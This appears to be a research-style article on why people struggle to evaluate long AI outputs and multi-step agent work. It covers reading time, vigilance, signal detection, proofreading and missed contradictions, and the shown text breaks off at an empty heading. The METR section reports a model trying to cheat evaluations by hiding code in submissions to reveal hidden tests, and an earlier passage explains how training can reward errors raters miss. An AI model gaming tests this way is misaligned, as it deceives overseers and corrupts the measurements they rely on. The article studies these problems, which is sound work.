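# Human evaluation of long documents and multi-step work products

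## What judging a long output involves

In human evaluation, people judge what an AI system has produced. Developers use these judgments to rank systems and to train them further. A judge can read and mark a one-paragraph answer in a minute or two. But AI systems now also write research reports, summaries of books, code changes across many files, and logs of tasks with many steps. A judge may need hours to read one of these outputs, and much longer to check whether it is right.

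Suppose a city's transport office asks an AI system whether to replace its diesel buses with electric ones, and the system returns a 10,000-word report that cites forty sources. An official who has to say whether the report is good has at least five separate tasks.

An evaluator judging a long report, such as one on electric buses, has to read it and check it against its sources. The report might give the batteries a life of twelve years when the manufacturer's data sheet gives eight. She also has to notice what is missing. If the report leaves out how far the buses run in winter, that doesn't make any sentence in it false, and she will find the gap only if she already knows that cold weather shortens the range. She has to compare distant parts, because the cost table on page 4 might assume 200 kilometres a day and the recommendation on page 27 might assume 300, and each figure looks reasonable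 on its own. Then she has to combine her findings into one verdict, which can mean deciding how to rate a report in which thirty-nine of the forty sources check out but the recommendation rests on the one that doesn't.

An evaluator may do some parts of judging a long output well and others badly, and a single overall score does not show which parts she did badly.

### Errors that nobody penalises

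The mark matters more once a developer uses it to train a model. In a common arrangement, people compare pairs of the model's outputs, a second model learns to predict which output people will prefer, and the developer adjusts the first model to produce outputs with a higher predicted preference. Where human judgment is the only check, an error affects training only if the judge notices it. If the official overlooks the battery life, a report with the wrong figure gets the same mark as one with the right figure, so training does not favor the correct report.

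Human marking can reward an error as well as miss it. A plain "twelve years" reads better than a paragraph explaining that the published figures conflict. If the plain but false figure gains *g* points for clarity, a reader who catches the error deducts *p* points, and a share *r* of readers catch it, then the expected effect on the mark is *g* − *rp*. Training therefore favours the error whenever *r* is smaller than *g*/*p*. With an illustrative gain of one point and penalty of five, the threshold is one reader in five. A developer can lower the threshold by telling readers to penalise errors more heavily, but the marking scale limits how far. If one reader in fifty catches the error, the penalty must exceed fifty points to outweigh a gain of one, which is impossible with a mark out of ten, and if no reader catches it, the size of the penalty makes no difference.

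Errors that readers miss also distort rankings. If one system makes four obvious errors and another makes two obvious errors and ten obscure ones, ordinary readers will tend to prefer the second.

### The terms, on one example

The official could give the bus report 7 out of 10, or say that she prefers it to a competing report. Either is a *whole-output rating*, one score or preference for the entire output. She could instead divide the report into *units*, small parts that she judges separately, such as "the batteries last twelve years" and "a new bus costs €500,000". In a *unit-by-unit judgment*, she gives each unit a verdict and then applies a rule to combine them. The simplest rule is to take the percentage of claims that are true, so a report with 180 true claims out of 200 gets 90%. That rule gives the battery life no more weight than the colour of the buses, and the missing passage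 about winter does not affect the score because it is not a unit of the report.

Measuring how well an official judged a report requires a *reference answer*, the verdict that counts as correct. Suppose an engineer spends a week on the report and lists 20 false claims. The official's flags count as correct if they match that list. But if the official flags a false claim that the engineer missed, it will be scored as an error.

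*Recall* is the share of the items a judge should find that she actually finds. If a document contains 20 false claims and she finds 12 of them, her recall is 60%.

*Precision* is the share of her flags that are right. If she flagged 15 claims to find those 12, her precision is 80%. She could raise her recall to 100% by flagging all 200 claims, but her precision would fall to 10%.

*Inter-annotator agreement* is how closely independent judges of the same material agree. If a second official reads the report and the two give the same verdict on 180 of the 200 claims, their raw agreement is 90%.

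That figure flatters them. Suppose each official flagged 20 claims and only 10 of the flags coincide. Two people who each flagged a tenth of the claims at random would both flag 1% of them and both pass 81%, and so would agree on 82% without reading a word. *Kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the two officials, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

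### Agreement is not accuracy

Neither raw agreement nor kappa uses the reference answer. Suppose both officials flag the same 6 false claims and nothing else. Their agreement is 100%, their kappa is 1, and their precision is perfect, but they have missed 14 of the 20 errors. Now suppose one official finds all 20 errors and the other flags nothing. Raw agreement is 90%, because both pass the 180 true claims, and kappa is 0. The second pair scores far lower on kappa than the first, even though one of its members found every error.

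Two readers will often miss the same errors, because some errors are hard for everyone to see. Consider the 20 false claims again, and suppose that each reader has a 90% chance of catching each of 10 easy ones and a 10% chance of catching each of 10 hard ones. A single reader finds half the errors on average. If all the errors were equally hard and the readers worked independently, a second reader would cut the average number missed from 10 to 5. With the mixture, both readers miss an average of 0.1 easy errors and 8.1 hard ones, so the second reader cuts the number only from 10 to 8.2. The two readers still give the same verdict on 82% of the errors, so a manager who looked only at agreement would see no sign of a problem.

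Disagreement between two readers is also ambiguous. One of them may have been careless, or the question may have no single correct answer, such as whether a report is persuasive enough for a council.

### The time it takes to read

All of this assumes that the judge has read the output. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, and fiction, which tends to use shorter words, at 260. Most adults read non-fiction at between 175 and 300 words a minute, which gives the following times.

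| Text | Length | Time at 238 words a minute | Time at 300 to 175 words a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 500 words | 2 minutes | 1.7 to 2.9 minutes |
| Report | 10,000 words | 42 minutes | 33 to 57 minutes |
| Book | 100,000 words | 7 hours | 5.6 to 9.5 hours |

A novel of the same length takes about 6.4 hours to read at the rate for fiction. These times cover only reading straight through, without rereading passages or opening sources.

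A judge who compares two outputs has to read both. A training set of 10,000 comparisons therefore takes about 700 hours of reading if the outputs are 500-word answers and about 14,000 hours if they are 10,000-word reports.

Checking a long document takes far longer than reading it. If each of the 200 claims in the bus report takes three minutes to look up (an assumption, and an optimistic one for technical sources), the official needs ten hours on top of her 42 minutes of reading. Checking the claims for consistency takes even longer, because 200 claims form 19,900 pairs, and comparing them all at five seconds a pair would take more than 27 hours. Nobody does this; readers rely on memory and guess which pairs might conflict.

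### How long the work behind an output has become

The number of words is a poor guide to the work behind them. A code change of forty lines may be the result of two days' search for a fault, and a reader who wants to know whether it is right may have to repeat part of the search. The best-known measure of this work is the *time horizon* of METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. METR pays specialists, mostly in software, to do a set of tasks against the clock, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. It then has an AI agent attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. In a simple form, the probability of success on a task of human length *t* is

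P = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% time horizon, the length at which the curve predicts success half the time. This is not a coin toss on every task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5 on tasks close to its horizon: it always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

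The horizon has grown quickly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR estimates of 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). Using a larger set of tasks introduced in January 2026, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024.

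The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as one person's time differs from another's, which would turn 12 hours into 5 or 28. Even an accurate estimate needs careful interpretation, because Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI systems. A rise from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

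METR is running out of tasks at the top of its range. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour estimate literally because the 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, METR has few very long tasks, and for many of those it has only guessed how long a human would take. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

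Judges can also miss cheating, which casts further doubt on results. METR (2026) reported in June that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how its staff detected and treated the model's attempts to cheat, such as hiding code in intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. Human reviewers at METR check the runs that software or a person has flagged, so a cheat that nobody flags counts as a success.

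Several of METR's caveats matter to anyone judging such work. The horizon describes how hard a task is for a person with little background in the project, not how long the agent runs. METR finds that agents finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. The reader's speed is still 238 words a minute. METR also excludes work that splits easily into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. In a long task, the later steps make sense only to someone who knows the earlier ones, which will also make it harder for a judge to divide the reading among several people. Most important, the tasks are tidy and a program can score them. Agents' performance dropped substantially when METR scored their work as a whole instead of by algorithm.

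OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the share of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks that its agents completed unaided rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026, and the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. That would put the 50% horizon on this work, the task length at which agents succeed half the time, at no more than a few hours, well short of the 12 hours METR measured in February. The two are not strictly comparable, since OpenAI estimated the task lengths and did the measuring itself. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes the gap as evidence that benchmarks of clear-cut tasks overstate what agents can do in messy settings. More troubling for a judge, assignments that look complete can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete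 nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026).

METR has begun to move towards work of this sort. Its update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), evaluates public models on abilities that matter for AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review, the update adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and models remain weaker where a task calls for judgment. In one task, the models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's researchers themselves scored the designs and found none useful.

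## Attention during long reading

During the Second World War, British aircrew watched radar screens for German submarines and missed some of them. In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned to find out why, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. In his laboratory version of the job, volunteers watched a clock hand move in steps and had to report when it occasionally jumped two steps at once. *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance* reports that his sessions lasted more than two hours and that even highly motivated people made mistakes. *The neuroelectrophysiological and behavioral effects of transcranial direct current stimulation* uses a modern version in which a dot moves every two seconds for about 33 minutes, and 32 of its roughly 1,000 moves are double jumps.

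*The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of research by Klein and Feltmate (2025), reports that the volunteers caught fewer double jumps as the session went on, and that the fall was clear after the first half hour. Psychologists call this fall in the detection of rare targets the *vigilance decrement*. In many later experiments, at least half of the final loss came within 15 minutes. *Predicting Human Performance III* estimated that the decline for simple visual signals ends at about 35 minutes, and described the total loss as small. If reading were like watching a clock, an official would read the last pages of a 42-minute report least attentively.

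### Why detection falls

One explanation is that monitoring uses up the watcher's limited mental resources faster than she can restore them. A second, underload, is that the task is so dull that her arousal falls. A third is that she misses the signal because her mind wanders.

Grier et al. (2003) cite evidence against underload. People doing vigilance tasks report a heavy mental workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire. This favours depletion, though staying alert through a boring job may itself feel like hard work. Mackworth's own results are also inconclusive. A half-hour break could remove the decrement, as all three accounts would predict, but so could a telephone call, which gives a tired watcher little rest. Urging people to pay special attention had no effect.

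Klein and Feltmate expect several causes to operate at once. They describe one that doesn't depend on fatigue or boredom. Watchers may begin by expecting more targets than there are, and report fewer as they learn how rare targets are. An analysis of 30 published studies strongly supported this idea. The idea implies that a watcher can miss more targets late in a session even if she sees them as well as ever.

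### Sensitivity and the criterion

Signal detection theory separates how well a person can tell errors from correct material from how readily she says "error". Suppose that each claim in the bus report gives the official some amount of doubt. Her doubt about true claims follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Her doubt about false claims follows the same curve with an average of 2. The distance between the averages, in standard deviations, is her *sensitivity*, written d′. She flags a claim when her doubt exceeds a threshold *c*, her *criterion*. Then

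hit rate = 1 − Φ(*c* − d′)

false-alarm rate = 1 − Φ(*c*)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. The hit rate is the same thing as recall. For a report with 20 false claims and 180 true ones, the formulas give:

| Sensitivity | Criterion | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | False claims found | True claims flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 84% | 16% | 17 | 29 |
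| 2 | 2 | 50% | 2% | 10 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 16% | 10 | 29 |

An official who moves her criterion from 1 to 2 finds seven fewer errors, but her precision rises from 37% to 71%. If her sensitivity drops from 2 to 1 instead, she loses the same seven errors with no gain in precision. Telling these cases apart requires counting her false alarms as well as the errors she found, because d′ equals *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate), where *z* is the inverse of Φ. Her manager can correct a strict criterion by telling her to flag anything doubtful. If her sensitivity has dropped, following that instruction would help her find more errors only by also raising many more false alarms.

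### What changes during a long watch

Researchers began to measure watchers' sensitivity and criterion in the early 1960s. John Swets, who helped develop signal detection theory, reviewed the experiments of the next two decades and concluded that watchers consistently adopt a stricter criterion as time passes. He found that a loss of sensitivity was unlikely in typical tasks and was about 20% where it did appear.

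According to Klein and Feltmate, See and colleagues (1995) came to a different conclusion. Their meta-analysis covered 42 studies from 1980 to 1992, with 138 experimental conditions. For each condition, they subtracted sensitivity in the last period from sensitivity in the first and divided the result by a measure of random variation. Sensitivity fell by an average of 0.71 on this scale, and the great majority of conditions showed some loss.

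Thomson and colleagues later argued that much of the apparent loss of sensitivity could be an artefact. A watcher who makes almost no false alarms at the start cannot make many fewer later. If her criterion becomes stricter, only her hits fall, and the formula gives a lower sensitivity. To test this, they asked people to pick out the names of four-legged animals from a series of words. One group also saw the names of other animals, which tempted them into false alarms. When the researchers compared responses to these lures with responses to the targets, they found a shift in the criterion but no change in sensitivity.

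Fraulini and colleagues disputed the argument and method of Thomson's group, and Klein and Feltmate think the group left out much of the evidence. Klein and Feltmate accept that a measured loss of sensitivity can be spurious, either because there are too few false alarms or because the watcher stopped attending for a while, but they consider it unwarranted to reject sensitivity loss in every vigilance task. In *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026) again attributed the decline in performance to a shift in criterion, for the task they used. The growing reluctance to report is better established than the loss of sensitivity, which probably occurs in some tasks but is of uncertain size.

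### Why rare errors get past people

People can also adopt a strict criterion because the material contains few targets. In an artificial baggage-screening task, Wolfe and colleagues (2005) cut the share of images with a target from 50% to 1%, and the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Later experiments have found this *low-prevalence effect* with letters, road hazards, mammograms and skin lesions.

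Part of the effect is what the arithmetic recommends. If a share *p* of claims is false, and the reader wants as many correct verdicts as possible, her best criterion is

*c* = d′/2 + ln((1 − *p*)/*p*)/d′

At a sensitivity of 2 and a prevalence of 50%, the best criterion is 1. At 10%, the rate in the bus report, it rises to 2.1, and she catches 46% of the errors. At 1% it is 3.3, and she catches only 10%. Wolfe's searchers did not raise their criterion nearly that far. The formula assumes that a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, which is rarely true when a city will use the report to decide how to spend its money. If missing an error is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the best criterion at 1% prevalence is 1 again.

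Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People were much less willing to report a target when targets were rare, by 1.8 standard deviations, but their sensitivity did not reliably change. Professional screeners and radiologists did not differ reliably from novices. The true shift in willingness may be smaller, because small studies tended to report larger shifts and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data. Most conditions had a prevalence between 2% and 5%, so there is less evidence for outputs with very few errors.

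Feedback after every item made the shift larger. Most of that feedback confirms that there was no target, so people learn to expect none. Judges of AI outputs usually get no such feedback, so the effect could weaken or even reverse for them. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items one at a time without feedback. As one category became rare, people widened their idea of what belonged in it. An annotator who has seen no serious error for an hour might therefore start to flag trivial ones. In some visual search experiments, however, withholding feedback removed the strict criterion but did not reliably produce this reversal.

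A reader usually looks for several kinds of error at once. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people searching for several kinds of target were more likely to find a target the more common its kind was. Similarly, a reader checking a report with many clumsy sentences and one wrong battery life might catch the clumsy sentences but miss the wrong battery life.

### Proofreading for an hour and for a day

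Proofreading experiments are closer to the official's task. *What impacts success in proofreading?* (Vitello, 2022) reviewed 26 experiments that compared paper with screens, two of which followed people long enough to show a decline.

Gould and Grischkowsky (1984) had 24 clerk-typists proofread for six one-hour periods. The texts contained about one spelling error per 150 words. On paper, the typists missed roughly 30% of the errors in both the first hour and the sixth. On screen, they missed between 30% and 35%, without a steady rise. This is a poor score for plain misspellings, even in the first hour.

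Wilkinson and Robinshaw (1987) gave 24 people, five of them with some proofreading experience, a text about the countryside and 50 minutes. The errors were misspellings, wrong capitals, and missing or extra spaces. The share they missed in each ten-minute period, estimated from a graph, was:

| Medium | 0–10 min | 10–20 min | 20–30 min | 30–40 min | 40–50 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | 22% | 25% | 25% | 22% | 25% |
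| Screen | 25% | 33% | 30% | 30% | 38% |

The number of errors that proofreaders missed rose on screen but barely changed on paper. The screen was a twelve-inch monitor with light green letters on darker green, so eyestrain may explain the rise as much as attention does. Vitello found no conclusive evidence that modern screens make proofreading worse in general.

Readers also miss some types of error more often than others. Creed and colleagues (1987) planted 18 errors in short texts, presumably six of each of three types, and had undergraduates read them once. On printed paper, the students found an average of 5.1 letter substitutions that changed the look of a word, 4.8 that left it looking similar, and 4.4 grammatical errors. On screen, the average for similar-looking substitutions dropped to 3.8.

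Readers can spot a misspelling from the word alone, but to notice a real word in the wrong place, such as "fake" for "cake", they have to consider what the sentence means. Shibata and colleagues (2015) gave 24 people four minutes to find five errors of meaning in a one-page newspaper article. They found about 60% on paper and 50% on a tablet. Typists and students in other experiments often found 70% or more of misspellings, but the texts and time limits differed, so the comparison only suggests that errors of meaning are harder to catch. Readers could at least detect these errors from the text itself. If a report gives the wrong figure in "The batteries last twelve years", the sentence is still well spelled and makes sense, so a reader can catch the error only by knowing or looking up the right figure.

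### How far the clock resembles a report

A false claim stays on the page, unlike a double jump, which is over in an instant. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws the same contrast between medical screening, where an image remains until the reader moves on, and vigilance experiments. According to Klein and Feltmate, the psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that people's performance does not decline over time when the signals persist. This helps to explain why the typists' performance held steady for six hours. But a reader who doesn't go back to a claim sees it only briefly, since a twenty-word sentence takes about five seconds to read at 238 words a minute.

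Parasuraman's analysis of the earlier experiments linked lost sensitivity to the combination of a fast pace, with events at least every 2.5 seconds, and a target that the watcher can recognise only by comparing it with something in memory. An official who spends three minutes checking each claim works far more slowly, but she still needs memory to notice that the daily distances on pages 4 and 27 conflict. In tasks that combined memory with letters, digits or other symbols, See and colleagues found losses of 0.76 at fast rates and 0.78 at slow rates, though from only eight conditions. A slow pace may therefore help her check single claims more than it helps her find contradictions.

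Following an argument also occupies the mind more than watching a clock does, which should reduce boredom but may draw attention away from checking. Reading and proofreading share only some component processes, according to *Reading and skimming from computer screens and books*, so an official who follows a report comfortably for two hours may not be checking it well throughout.

### Annotators over several weeks

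Annotation projects last much longer than laboratory sessions. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) followed three students who labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Their agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch of 500 tweets to 0.60 in the seventh, measured with a form of kappa that does not penalise annotators for all favouring one label. Two of the students also began to repeat the same label in longer runs, which the researchers took as a sign that they were labelling without paying attention. The increase was modest, from an average run of about 1.4 or 1.5 labels to between 1.7 and 1.9. Putting the final labels in random order would give runs of about 1.6.

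The students sped up with practice, as annotators generally do, from about 20 seconds a tweet to under 9. Hurrying did not cause their disagreement, because their speed increased most before agreement started to fall, and agreement fell most sharply after their speed had levelled off.

The three students agreed less when more time separated their labels for the same tweet. When all three labelled it within a minute, kappa was 0.98, and when more than a day separated the first label from the last, it was 0.65. The average interval in the seventh batch was over 20 days, but that batch overlapped with preparation for end-of-semester exams, so the effects of fatigue, deadlines and scheduling are hard to separate. The students had no access to one another's labels, but conversation could also explain the near-perfect agreement within a minute. The drop in agreement does not show that the later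 labels were less accurate. The study supports tracking annotators over time, but it does not provide a rate of decline for people who judge long AI outputs.

### Breaks, feedback and planted errors

The laboratory evidence for short breaks is good. In one experiment on a version of Mackworth's clock, a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced both the fall in detections and the slowing of responses. The official could take eight such pauses in her 42 minutes, which would take four minutes in total. Rotating readers might work for the same reason, but these experiments tested only interruptions, and someone who takes over a report at page 15 does not know the assumptions made on page 4.

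Mackworth found that telling people how they were doing could reduce or remove the decline in detection over time, but item-by-item feedback makes people less willing to report a target when targets are rare. What the feedback emphasises also seems to matter. In a mammography task that Caruso and colleagues describe, summaries that exaggerated people's misses made them too ready to report a cancer. A manager who wants more errors flagged could tell readers what they missed instead of giving them an overall score, and accept more false alarms.

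Planted errors raise the prevalence directly. Suppose 2 of the report's 200 claims are false, and a manager secretly makes 18 more false. The prevalence rises from 1% to 10%. If the official has a sensitivity of 2 and adjusts fully to the new rate, her chance of catching each real error rises from 10% to 46%, but she also raises about three false alarms.

Experiments have been less encouraging than this calculation. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of helping people find rare targets, including slowing their responses and having them search in pairs. Only brief periods of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, but they also increased false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that planted trials do reduce the low-prevalence effect. In breast screening,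 however, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that they gave no better sensitivity than having two people screen each case.

Planted errors can serve as an attention check, because whoever planted them knows where they are. If a reviewer finds 12 of 20 planted errors, her estimated recall is 60%. If she also finds 6 real errors, the report probably contains about 10 (6/0.6). This estimate holds only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones, and obvious misspellings are easier to find than factual errors such as a wrong battery life. If her recall on real errors is only 30%, the report probably contains about 20, and she has missed about 14 of them.

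## What readers remember and what they skip

An official can be alert on page 27 of the bus report and still not notice that its 300 kilometres a day conflict with the 200 on page 4. She is comparing the new figure with her memory of page 4, and people remember rather little of a text exactly as it was written.

Readers soon forget a text's exact wording. They remember its individual statements for longer, and they remember longest a general picture of the situation it describes, which psychologists call a *situation model*. This model combines information from the text with what the reader already knew or inferred. A week later, the official may remember that electric buses suit short city routes without knowing whether the report stated it. Reading this way is efficient for most purposes, but it causes trouble for a judge because contradictions often lie in details she doesn't remember.

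*What Causes Children's Failures to Detect Inconsistencies in Text* distinguishes two ways of missing a contradiction. The reader may not have stored both statements in memory, or may have stored both but never compared them. Adults can fail in the second way because they do not search their memory at every sentence. On one influential account, the words of the current sentence automatically bring to mind earlier material that resembles them, and the reader notices a conflict only if the right statement is recalled. If page 27 mentions "the distance each bus covers in a day", the phrase may remind the reader of the figure from page 4, whereas "at the assumed level of use" is a much weaker cue.

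The psychologists Jason Albrecht and Edward O'Brien studied this process with pairs of stories that were identical except for one inconsistency. People took longer to read a sentence about a character if it clashed with what they had learned about that character earlier. Later experiments varied the distance between the conflicting sentences and sometimes gave readers other information to remember as they read. This extra load weakened their response to inconsistencies, and distance made a reliable difference only without it. A judge who keeps a dozen marking criteria in her head may be reading under a similar load.

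Readers can slow down at an inconsistency without noticing it. In the experiments in *Text validation*, people asked whether sentences were consistent with the text missed almost half of the inconsistencies. When the researchers turned the same sentences into direct questions, people answered about as accurately for the inconsistent items as for the consistent ones, so they apparently knew the facts they had failed to use. It may therefore be better to ask the official "How far does each bus travel in a day?" than "Is the report consistent?"

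### Contradictions in plain view

In *The illusion of knowing*, Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982) told 94 psychology students to search short texts for contradictions. Half the students read single paragraphs on the Black Death, currency devaluation and politics in the media. The other half read the same paragraphs after two introductory paragraphs. Every contradiction was between the last two sentences, and the students had no time limit. They then rated their understanding on a scale from 1 to 4.

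The researchers also varied the phrasing of the contradictions. After a sentence about erratic changes in public opinion, one version of the final sentence referred to "this stability", as if the reader already knew of it. Another version presented the stability as a new conclusion. Each student read one contradiction of each kind.

| Text | Contradiction phrased as | Missed | Missed, with understanding rated 3 or 4 |
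|---|---|---|---|
| One paragraph | Known information | 5 of 47 | 3 of 47 |
| One paragraph | New information | 15 of 47 | 7 of 47 |
| Three paragraphs | Known information | 17 of 47 | 11 of 47 |
| Three paragraphs | New information | 29 of 47 | 24 of 47 |

The introduction raised the number of missed contradictions from 20 to 46 out of 94, even though the conflicting sentences were still next to each other. Glenberg and colleagues suggest that a longer text gives readers more ideas to connect a new sentence to, and they may pick one that it doesn't contradict. When readers see a phrase like "this stability", they look back for what it refers to, but they add a new conclusion to what they already have without looking back.

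Reluctance to report does not seem to explain the result, although it explains much of the decline in long watches. In texts without a contradiction, the students who read three paragraphs wrongly flagged the last two sentences slightly more often than the others did (19% against 15%).

The students' confidence was a poor guide to their success. Those who read three paragraphs rated their confidence 3 or 4 in 35 of the 46 cases where they missed the contradiction and in 40 of the 48 where they found it. Glenberg and Epstein later had people read 15 short texts and again found that confidence did not predict test performance. Readers appear to assume that they understand until they meet a problem, such as an unfamiliar technical term. A fluent report has few such problems, so a manager learns little by asking the official how sure she is that she understood it.

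Glenberg's group had earlier tried a 1,600-word text, which is closer to a real report. Its last marked passage contradicted something readers could infer from earlier pages. In the second of two unpublished experiments, 95% of readers were confident that they understood this passage, and none said in interviews that they had noticed the contradiction. But the instructions had not mentioned contradictions. Also, only 63% and 47% of readers were confident that they understood the two earlier marked passages, so many may never have grasped the idea that the last passage contradicted.

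Readers can also reason a contradiction away. In *Failures to Detect Contradictions in a Text*, Otero and Kintsch (1992) gave people brief paragraphs with contradictory statements and later asked them to recall the text. Those who had missed the contradiction often recalled only one of the statements or neither, or offered an explanation that reconciled them. Otero and Kintsch reproduced these results in a computer model by assuming that such readers believe too strongly in their overall interpretation of the text, or in what they thought beforehand. The simulation shows only that excessive belief would be enough to cause the failures. If readers do miss contradictions for this reason, a report that opens by saying electric buses are cheaper makes its own contrary figures harder to notice.

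### Plot holes

In *Finding Flawed Fictions*, Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025) tested people on complete but short stories. They used language models to pick a fact from the beginning of a story, rewrite the story as if that fact were false, and join the original beginning to the rewritten remainder. In one resulting story, a traveller eats supper with some girls and supposedly never sees them again, but they keep appearing in later scenes. Paid readers confirmed that each contradiction was real.

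Nine undergraduates studying English then judged 50 stories, with three responses per story, and could earn a bonus for accuracy. The stories in the full collection average 731 words, or about three minutes' reading, and the researchers allowed for about 15 minutes a story. The students flagged 64% of the flawed stories, and 84% of the stories they flagged were flawed.

The students were better at recognizing that a story had a plot hole than at finding it. Ahuja and colleagues also calculated a stricter score that required readers to point to the right sentences in a flawed story, and the students averaged 0.68. If half of their 50 stories were flawed, as in the full collection, that score implies they located the planted contradiction in only about half of the flawed ones.

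If half of the stories contained an error, rarity cannot explain these misses. Ahuja and colleagues attribute them to overlooked details and limited working memory, which also hampers people who review large code changes. They kept the stories under about 1,200 words to reduce the burden on the people checking them. They did not measure human performance on a second set of stories of up to 4,000 words, so the study gives no detection rate for anything near the length of a 10,000-word report.

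Authors miss contradictions even in long documents they know well. In *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents*, Lovering and colleagues (2026) had the AI model GPT-5 search 50 research papers for inconsistencies. They accepted 136 of its 196 suggestions as real inconsistencies that the papers' authors had missed, nearly three per paper. The papers probably contained more, since even the best models in the study missed almost half of the inconsistencies in the test set.

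### Local errors, cross-passage errors and omissions

A *local error* is one that a reader can find by checking a single passage, sometimes against a source. Misspellings and columns that do not add up are local errors. So is the twelve-year battery life, since the official needs only that sentence and the manufacturer's data sheet to find the mistake. She can check passages for local errors in any order and divide the pages with a colleague.

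Readers who concentrate on local errors may find it harder to follow the argument. In an eye-tracking experiment, people checking spelling read more slowly and evenly than people reading normally, but understood less of the text.

The two daily distances are a *cross-passage error*, a conflict that a reader can notice only with both passages in view or in memory. If the official reads the first 20 pages and her colleague reads the rest, neither will find it, however careful they are.

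An *omission*, such as the bus report's failure to mention winter, isn't located in any passage. Readers can occasionally notice one from the text alone, though not in the bus report. Ahuja and colleagues describe a fairy tale in which a dragon begins a year-long sleep, his brothers wake him, and he chases a prince. A model's summary left out the waking, so a sleeping dragon chased the prince. A reader could tell that something was missing without having seen the original.

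### Why readers leave a page

The experiments so far concern people who read everything, but a judge with a pile of reports may skim. In *So Much to Read, So Little Time* (2016), a review of speed-reading research, Rayner and colleagues report that people can skim at two to four times their usual reading speed, but they understand less. At that speed the bus report takes 10 to 21 minutes instead of 42. People are unlikely to be able to read faster without losing understanding, because the eyes move in jumps and take in only a limited amount of text at each pause.

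What a skimmer loses depends on where she looks. Psychologists have borrowed a theory from biology to explain her choices. A bird feeding on a berry bush finds fewer berries the longer it stays, and at some point it does better to fly to another bush. Suppose that a reader gains *g*(*t*) units of information from *t* seconds on a passage and needs *τ* seconds to reach the next one. If all the passages are alike, she learns most per second by leaving when

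*g*′(*t*) = *g*(*t*) / (*t* + *τ*)

The left side is the rate at which she is still learning from this passage. The right side is her average rate, including the time spent moving. Suppose *g*(*t*) = *t*/(*t* + 10), so that she gets half of a passage's information in the first ten seconds and the rest more and more slowly. She should then leave after √(10*τ*) seconds. If she needs 2.5 seconds to reach the next passage, she should leave after 5 seconds with a third of the information. If she needs 10 seconds, she should stay for 10 and take half. In an earlier experiment by Geoffrey Duggan and Stephen Payne, readers who had to click a button to see a page did read more of it at each visit.

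Reader and Payne (2007) proposed that readers follow a simple rule, *satisficing*, in which they stay with a text while it seems good enough and move on when what they gain from it drops below some threshold. The alternative is *sampling*, in which they look at all the texts before choosing the best. Participants had either 7 or 15 minutes to read four online texts about the human heart, each around 1,500 words long. Satisficing was much more common than sampling, and it worked reasonably well, in that people who knew more spent longer on the harder texts. When the researchers supplied an outline of each text, sampling became the most common strategy, but people learned no more.

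The foraging rule suits someone who wants to learn about buses better than someone who has to judge a report about them. When the report gives the daily distance a second time, a forager skips the sentence because it seems to offer nothing new, and so misses the chance to notice that the figure has changed.

### What skimmers retain

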